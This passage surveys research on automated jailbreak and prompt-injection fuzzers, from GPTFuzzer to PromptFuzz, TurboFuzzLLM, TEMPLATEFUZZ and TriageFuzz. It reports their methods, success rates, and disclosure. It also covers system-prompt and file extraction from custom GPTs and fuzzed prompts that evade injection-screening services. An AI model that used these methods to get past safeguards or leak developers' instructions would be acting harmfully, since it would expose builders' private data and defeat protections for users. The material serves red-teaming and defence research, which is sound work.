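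With up to 500 queries per question, the fuzzer jailbroke GPT-3.5 on an average of 96.85 of the 100 questions and Llama-2 on 90. It needed about 225 queries per question on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama-2, which Yu and colleagues estimated to cost roughly 5 and 6 US cents. When the fuzzer searched for templates that worked across all the questions, the top-1 and top-5 success rates were 89% and 93% on GPT-3.5, and 58% and 85% on Llama-2. The Llama-2 rates are close to the 60% and 87% from 2023, although the new questions were harder.

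The templates again transferred well to most other models. The top-5 ASR was above 80% on seven of them, including PaLM 2, an early version of Claude and the larger Llama-2 models. It was lowest on Google's Gemini 1.0, then a very recent model. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had probably red-teamed Gemini extensively, but they had no direct evidence.

Both papers use Llama-2 to compare MCTS-Explore with other ways of selecting seeds. Round-robin selection takes the seeds in turn. UCB (upper confidence bound) uses much the same score as MCTS-Explore but treats the seeds as one flat list instead of a tree.

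| Seed selection | GPTFuzzer, top-1 and top-5 ASR | LLM-Fuzzer, top-1 and top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37%, 55% | 34%, 56% |
| Round-robin | 29%, 59% | 29%, 57% |
| UCB | 55%, 81% | 54%, 82% |
| Ordinary tree search | not tested | 50%, 78% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60%, 87% | 58%, 85% |

Any selection method that uses rewards beats random and round-robin selection by a wide margin, and the differences among reward-based methods are smaller. In the 2024 results, MCTS-Explore leads UCB by only three or four points, about the same as the standard deviation of its own rates over the five runs. UCB is much simpler and may be nearly as good.

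The fuzzer does not depend heavily on any one mutator either. When Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time, the top-1 ASR fell from 58% to between 51% and 56%. Removing expand or crossover lowered it most, while the drops from removing shorten or rephrase were small enough to be due to chance. Using only one mutator was much worse. In the 2023 paper, crossover alone reached 47% and shorten alone 23%.

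### Later tests by other researchers

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested GPTFuzzer again on 100 different questions, with 80 queries for each. As a baseline, they sent each question 80 times without a template. GPTFuzzer got forbidden answers to 39% of the questions on Llama-2, compared with 9% for the baseline, and to 34% on GPT-4o, compared with 11%. On Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded on 1% of the questions, compared with 9% for the baseline, so the templates made a forbidden answer less likely.

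The Llama-2 figure does not contradict the earlier 90%, since LLM-Fuzzer needed 345 queries per question on average. Luo and Han also used a different model for the rewriting and a different judge, the HarmBench classifier. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that about one in six responses flagged by a HarmBench classifier were harmless according to human labels. Some of the successes with plain questions may therefore be false alarms, which become more likely over 80 attempts.

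Safety training may explain the result on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han found that three well-known role-playing templates also did worse than plain questions on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and they suspect developers trained the models to resist such characters. Many of GPTFuzzer's seeds use similar role-playing. But on GPT-4o, where the three fixed templates never worked in five attempts per question, GPTFuzzer succeeded on a third of the questions. Rewriting the seeds probably helped, although GPTFuzzer also had many more attempts.

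Models from different developers still vary widely in their resistance to templates. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 19 attacks on 49 models. One old role-playing template had the second-highest average success rate, 15%, but fewer than 3% of all attempts succeeded against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers newer models and counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

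### Disclosure and defences

In both papers, Xing and his co-authors argue for full transparency about their methods, so that developers can use the methods to test and strengthen models. They informed the companies behind the commercial models before publication. They published their code and the oracle but offered the collection of successful templates only to researchers with a verified university email address.

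Withholding the templates offers limited protection because the published code can produce new ones, as Yu and colleagues point out in the notes to the code. They estimate that finding a template for a new question costs a few cents.

The 2023 paper also argues that the added harm was "currently minimal" because human-written templates were already so effective. That was fair for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, where the best human-written template worked for 99 of the 100 questions, but not for Llama-2. No human-written template had worked on Llama-2 for 46 of the questions, and the fuzzer succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five best seeds.

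The practical harm from Llama-2 may still have been small, because it was a modest model for its time and anyone with its weights could retrain it to stop refusing. But the templates also worked better than human-written ones on commercial models, whose weights are not public. The 2024 paper no longer makes the claim, which would have been hard to reconcile with an experiment on questions that no human-written template could get a model to answer.

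Yu and colleagues doubt that the obvious defences are enough. They argue that a blacklist of known templates can never be complete and may block legitimate prompts. They also argue that fine-tuning a model to refuse known templates is expensive and cannot cover undiscovered ones. In the 2024 paper they are more hopeful about training, and suggest that developers add the fuzzer's templates to their training data and use the fuzzer to look for remaining weaknesses.

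Luo and Han's results partly support these doubts. Training seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4 very resistant to templates like GPTFuzzer's, more so than the pessimism in the 2023 paper would suggest. But an attack that hides the forbidden request in a sequence of other prompts still succeeded on 60% of the questions with the same model.

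## Prompt injection and later fuzzers, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, two months after the GPTFuzzer preprint appeared, OpenAI began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs. Xing and four colleagues at Northwestern soon tested whether other users could extract what the builders had put into these GPTs. They tested for vulnerability to prompt injection, which overrides a developer's instructions, rather than jailbreaks.

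### Custom GPTs

Building a custom GPT takes no programming. The builder writes plain-language instructions, which become part of the system prompt, and can upload files for the model to consult. An optional code interpreter lets the model write and run programs, for example to analyse data. Anyone who obtains the instructions and files can copy the product, and the files may contain private information.

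Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 16 custom GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by other people. The test had three steps:

1. They scanned each GPT through OpenAI's programming interface, which returned details that the website did not show, such as the names and sizes of uploaded files.
2. They sent a short handwritten prompt asking for the system prompt or a file. The wording depended on what they wanted and on whether the GPT had a code interpreter.
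3. They checked the response and tried again if it was a refusal or broke off early, up to three attempts in all.

They extracted the system prompt from 210 of the 216 GPTs, or 97%, and files from all 24 GPTs where they tried to. The six failures were all on GPTs without a code interpreter. Some of the extracted prompts contained an instruction never to reveal them. The team presumably had no originals to check most of these prompts against, so some may be inexact.

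Many builders relied on such defensive instructions, one of which had been viewed over half a million times on Twitter. To test it, Yu and colleagues built four GPTs protected by this instruction or a similar one for files. Four of the researchers, all experienced in attacking language models, each had ten attempts at every GPT.

| Protected item | Code interpreter | Experts who succeeded, out of 4 | Attempts they needed |
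|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Off | 1 | 9 |
| System prompt | On | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| File | Off | 4 | 1 to 8 |
| File | On | 4 | 1 to 5 |

The code interpreter helped because an expert could ask for a calculation on the protected text, which the defensive instruction did not forbid. The instruction protecting the file told the GPT to refuse requests for the file, but a question about the GPT's own instructions sometimes made it reveal the file's contents.

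Yu and colleagues conclude that defensive instructions are inadequate. They advise builders to disable the code interpreter where they can and to keep confidential information out of prompts and files. The instruction did work better in one case, stopping three of the four experts from getting the system prompt when the interpreter was off. But a real attacker would not have to stop after ten attempts, and the one prompt that succeeded in that case also worked on the other three GPTs.

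The team told OpenAI about its findings before publishing them. Customisation may also make jailbreaks easier by weakening a model's built-in defences, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025).

The 2023 study used only handwritten prompts, but other researchers soon automated this kind of attack. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes one of their tools, PLeak, which optimises prompts to make an application reveal its instructions.

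### PromptFuzz

PromptFuzz (2024) applies fuzzing to prompt injection. Jiahao Yu, GPTFuzzer's first author, wrote it with Shao, Miao and Shi. Xing is not an author, but PromptFuzz builds on GPTFuzzer, which he co-wrote, and uses the same five kinds of mutator and a version of its tree search.

Yu's team tested it on data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account with written instructions to a language model. The model reads some of these instructions before the attacker's text and some after it. An attacker can win by getting the model to reveal the account's access code (message extraction) or to print a set phrase that opens the account (output hijacking). The oracle therefore only has to search the response for the code or the phrase, which is much simpler than judging whether an answer is harmful and leaves less room for false alarms.

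PromptFuzz works in two stages. In the first, it applies every mutator to each of 80 human-written attack prompts and tries the results on 50 practice defences. It ranks the original prompts by how well their mutated versions do and keeps the best 50. It ranks the mutators in the same way, so it can use the better ones more often, and saves each mutator's most successful prompts as examples.

In the second stage, PromptFuzz uses its queries on 150 new defences. It selects a seed by tree search, picks a mutator, and shows the rewriting model three saved examples similar to the seed. It stops testing a new prompt once the prompt can no longer reach half of the best success rate so far. Suppose the best prompt has breached 90 of the 150 defences. A new prompt that fails on the first 106 can breach at most 44, which is less than half of 90, so PromptFuzz drops it and saves the remaining queries.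 A dropped prompt does not enter the seed pool, even if it has had a few successes.

The team ran this on GPT-3.5 with up to 150,000 queries for each kind of attack, at a cost of about $30. For comparison, they adapted GPTFuzzer with the same kind of seeds, a suitable oracle and the same number of queries. The table shows the percentage of defences breached, averaged over five runs for the two fuzzers.

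| Method | Extraction: best prompt | Extraction: any of the best five | Extraction: any prompt | Hijacking: best prompt | Hijacking: any of the best five | Hijacking: any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written seeds | 20.7 | 44.0 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 38.7 | 80.0 |
| Adapted GPTFuzzer | 35.3 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 52.7 | 77.3 | 94.7 |
| PromptFuzz | 64.9 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 75.3 | 86.0 | 98.5 |

For hijacking, the improvement over GPTFuzzer depended on ranking the seeds and stopping early. Without either one, PromptFuzz's best prompt breached only about 41% of the defences, fewer than GPTFuzzer's. For extraction, removing any single component lowered the result by at most six percentage points. PromptFuzz also depends on good seeds, but its best prompt still succeeded about a quarter of the time against defences that no human-written seed had breached.

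These figures, like GPTFuzzer's headline rates, come from the same defences that the search used to find its best prompts. Yu's team therefore also entered the live Tensor Trust game with ten of the prompts. Within two hours they ranked seventh among more than 4,000 accounts. They broke into four of the other nine accounts in the top ten but failed against the top four.

They then tried six prompts on 20 popular applications. One extracted the system prompt from nine of ten custom GPTs and from four of ten applications in another store, Coze. The group had warned OpenAI months earlier. Some applications refused in the exact words of the defensive instruction that the 2023 study had tested, so builders were still using it.

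Training worked better than defensive instructions. OpenAI had described a way to train models to prioritise the developer's instructions over conflicting text in the input, but had not released its data. Yu's team built a similar dataset of 1,940 examples and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on it. The best human-written seed then breached fewer than 5% of the defences. When the team ran PromptFuzz again on the fine-tuned model, the prompts it found together still breached over 40% of the defences, although the best single prompt breached only a little over 10%.

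The prompts that worked against the fine-tuned model were also harder to detect. The team submitted its 20 best prompts of each kind to two commercial services that screen for prompt injection. Prompts developed against the ordinary model got past the services at most 5% of the time. Those developed against the fine-tuned model got past one service 90% of the time for extraction and 70% for hijacking, and past the other 40% and 45% of the time. Yu's team suggests that the fuzzer had to find stealthier prompts to beat the stronger model. The exact rates are uncertain because the 20 prompts in a group may be close variants of one another, but the result suggests that the effects of separate defences shouldn't be added up as if they were independent.

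### Fuzzing without human templates

PromptFuzz changed GPTFuzzer's target but still needed human-written seeds. Other researchers tried to remove that need. In *PAPILLON* (2025), Gong, Li and colleagues argue that methods like GPTFuzzer depend heavily on the quality and variety of their seeds, and become less effective once developers have dealt with the original jailbreaks. A tester also has to find a suitable template among many, which takes time.

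PAPILLON starts with an empty pool. It first tries each question a few times, typically five, with prompts that a language model writes for that question. It then spends its remaining queries on the questions for which no prompt worked. A RoBERTa model checks each response for forbidden content, and ChatGPT checks that the response answers the question. Gong and colleagues report a success rate of over 80% on GPT-4. The drawback is that PAPILLON fits its prompts to individual questions, whereas a successful GPTFuzzer template can be reused on many.

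Gohil (2025), in *JBFuzz*, still used seeds but wrote new ones, and replaced the slow parts of the fuzzer with a lighter mutator and judge. The tool succeeded on an average of 99% of questions across nine models. A developer could still train a model to recognise its seeds.

### Fuzzing with fewer queries

GPTFuzzer's other main limitation is that it can need hundreds of queries per question. The queries cost little, but companies limit how fast users can send them and may suspend accounts that repeatedly attempt jailbreaks.

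Goel, Wu and colleagues at Amazon (*TurboFuzzLLM*, 2025) chose GPTFuzzer as the basis for their red teaming because its templates work with any question. In practice, they found three problems with GPTFuzzer: it had too few mutators, its templates often succeeded on the same easy questions, and it tried every new template on every question, however poor the template was.

TurboFuzzLLM, by Goel and colleagues, adds five mutators and learns which ones suit which templates. It also stops testing a template early if it fails on a random tenth of the questions, a much stricter rule than PromptFuzz's. A special mutator that leaves the template unchanged lets dropped templates return later. Early stopping matters most to the results. On GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions with it and 31% without it, compared with 28% for GPTFuzzer. Goel and colleagues also used the successful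 prompts as training data to make models more resistant, as the GPTFuzzer papers recommend.

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mutates the chat template, the fixed format that software puts a conversation into before a chat model reads it. This format marks where each message begins and who wrote it, whereas a jailbreak template is text that a user types. TEMPLATEFUZZ starts from the developer's default chat template, so it needs no human-written jailbreaks as seeds. It also checks that the model can still answer ordinary questions correctly, because a damaged template can produce nonsense. Anyone running an open-weight model can edit its chat template, but they could often retrain the model to stop refusing instead. On commercial models, an attacker can only imitate the format inside a prompt.

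A fourth approach addresses a basic problem in fuzzing chatbots, which is that a refusal doesn't show how close the prompt came to working. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, found that a few words in a prompt usually account for most of the refusal, and that different models tend to refuse the same prompts. Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, therefore uses an open-weight model as a stand-in for the target and estimates from its internal activity which words matter most. Another model then rewrites the passages around those words. LEMNA similarly identified the bytes behind a neural network's decision about where a function starts.

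The stand-in also gives every failed prompt a score s between 0 and 1 for how strongly it leans towards refusal. TriageFuzz then divides the next round of rewriting among the failed prompts, giving prompt i the share

wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the failed prompts and the constant τ sets how strongly the fuzzer favours low scores. If τ is 0.25, for example, a prompt with a score of 0.4 gets about seven times as many new versions as one with a score of 0.9. The score does roughly the job that branch counters do in ordinary fuzzing, by identifying failures worth building on.

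### How GPTFuzzer compares

Papers on these newer tools used GPTFuzzer as a baseline, usually allowing it far fewer queries than the original paper did. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method succeeded.

| Test | Model | Queries allowed per question | GPTFuzzer | Newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 on average | 28% | TurboFuzzLLM 98% |
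| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 25 | 3% | TriageFuzz 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 74% | TriageFuzz 94.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 50 | 16% | TurboFuzzLLM 40%, TEMPLATEFUZZ 90% |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 100 | 30% | TurboFuzzLLM 66%, TEMPLATEFUZZ 94% |

GPTFuzzer does badly with few queries, except on models with weak safety training. Luo and Han, who had no fuzzer of their own to promote, got similar results with 80 queries. The rates for the newer methods deserve more caution because the methods' own developers reported most of them.

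TEMPLATEFUZZ judges responses with a set of rules that look for telltale words. In a check against human labels, these rules wrongly flagged 8% of refusals as jailbreaks. If those errors were independent, a model that refused all 50 attempts would still have at least one refusal flagged about 98% of the time. GPTFuzzer's low score under the same conditions suggests that false alarms were much rarer on responses to its attacks. But the 8% comes from responses to TEMPLATEFUZZ's own attacks, so some of TEMPLATEFUZZ's successes may not be real.

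GPTFuzzer does much better when it can make many queries. Shen and colleagues also ran each fuzzer for 100 rounds on twelve open-weight models, with 520 questions available for each new template. GPTFuzzer's best template worked on 69% of the questions on average, and its best five together on 89%. TurboFuzzLLM reached 68% and 84%. Both trailed TEMPLATEFUZZ, but Shen and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour either older tool over the other. TurboFuzzLLM's main advantage over GPTFuzzer therefore seems to be that it needs fewer queries, which matters a great deal to an attacker whom a company might block and much less to a developer testing its own model.

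Defences may be a bigger problem for GPTFuzzer than the number of queries it needs. Researchers who compared jailbreak methods on nine models for the 2025 ACL conference found that attacks built from existing prompts can succeed often, but that filters can catch them because their prompts resemble one another. One filter cut the success rate of such an attack to zero. PromptFuzz's results against the two screening services suggest that a fuzzer might adapt to a defence if it searched with that defence in place, but those results are for prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

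GPTFuzzer's published results seem to stop at models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The newer fuzzers have not been tested on much newer models. Chen and colleagues' commercial targets included GPT-4o, and the most recent model Shen and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these comparisons covers the strongest models of late 2026. GPTFuzzer's failure on Claude Sonnet 4 gives little reason to expect that its original seeds would work on those models, but nobody seems to have published a test with newer seeds and a large number of queries.
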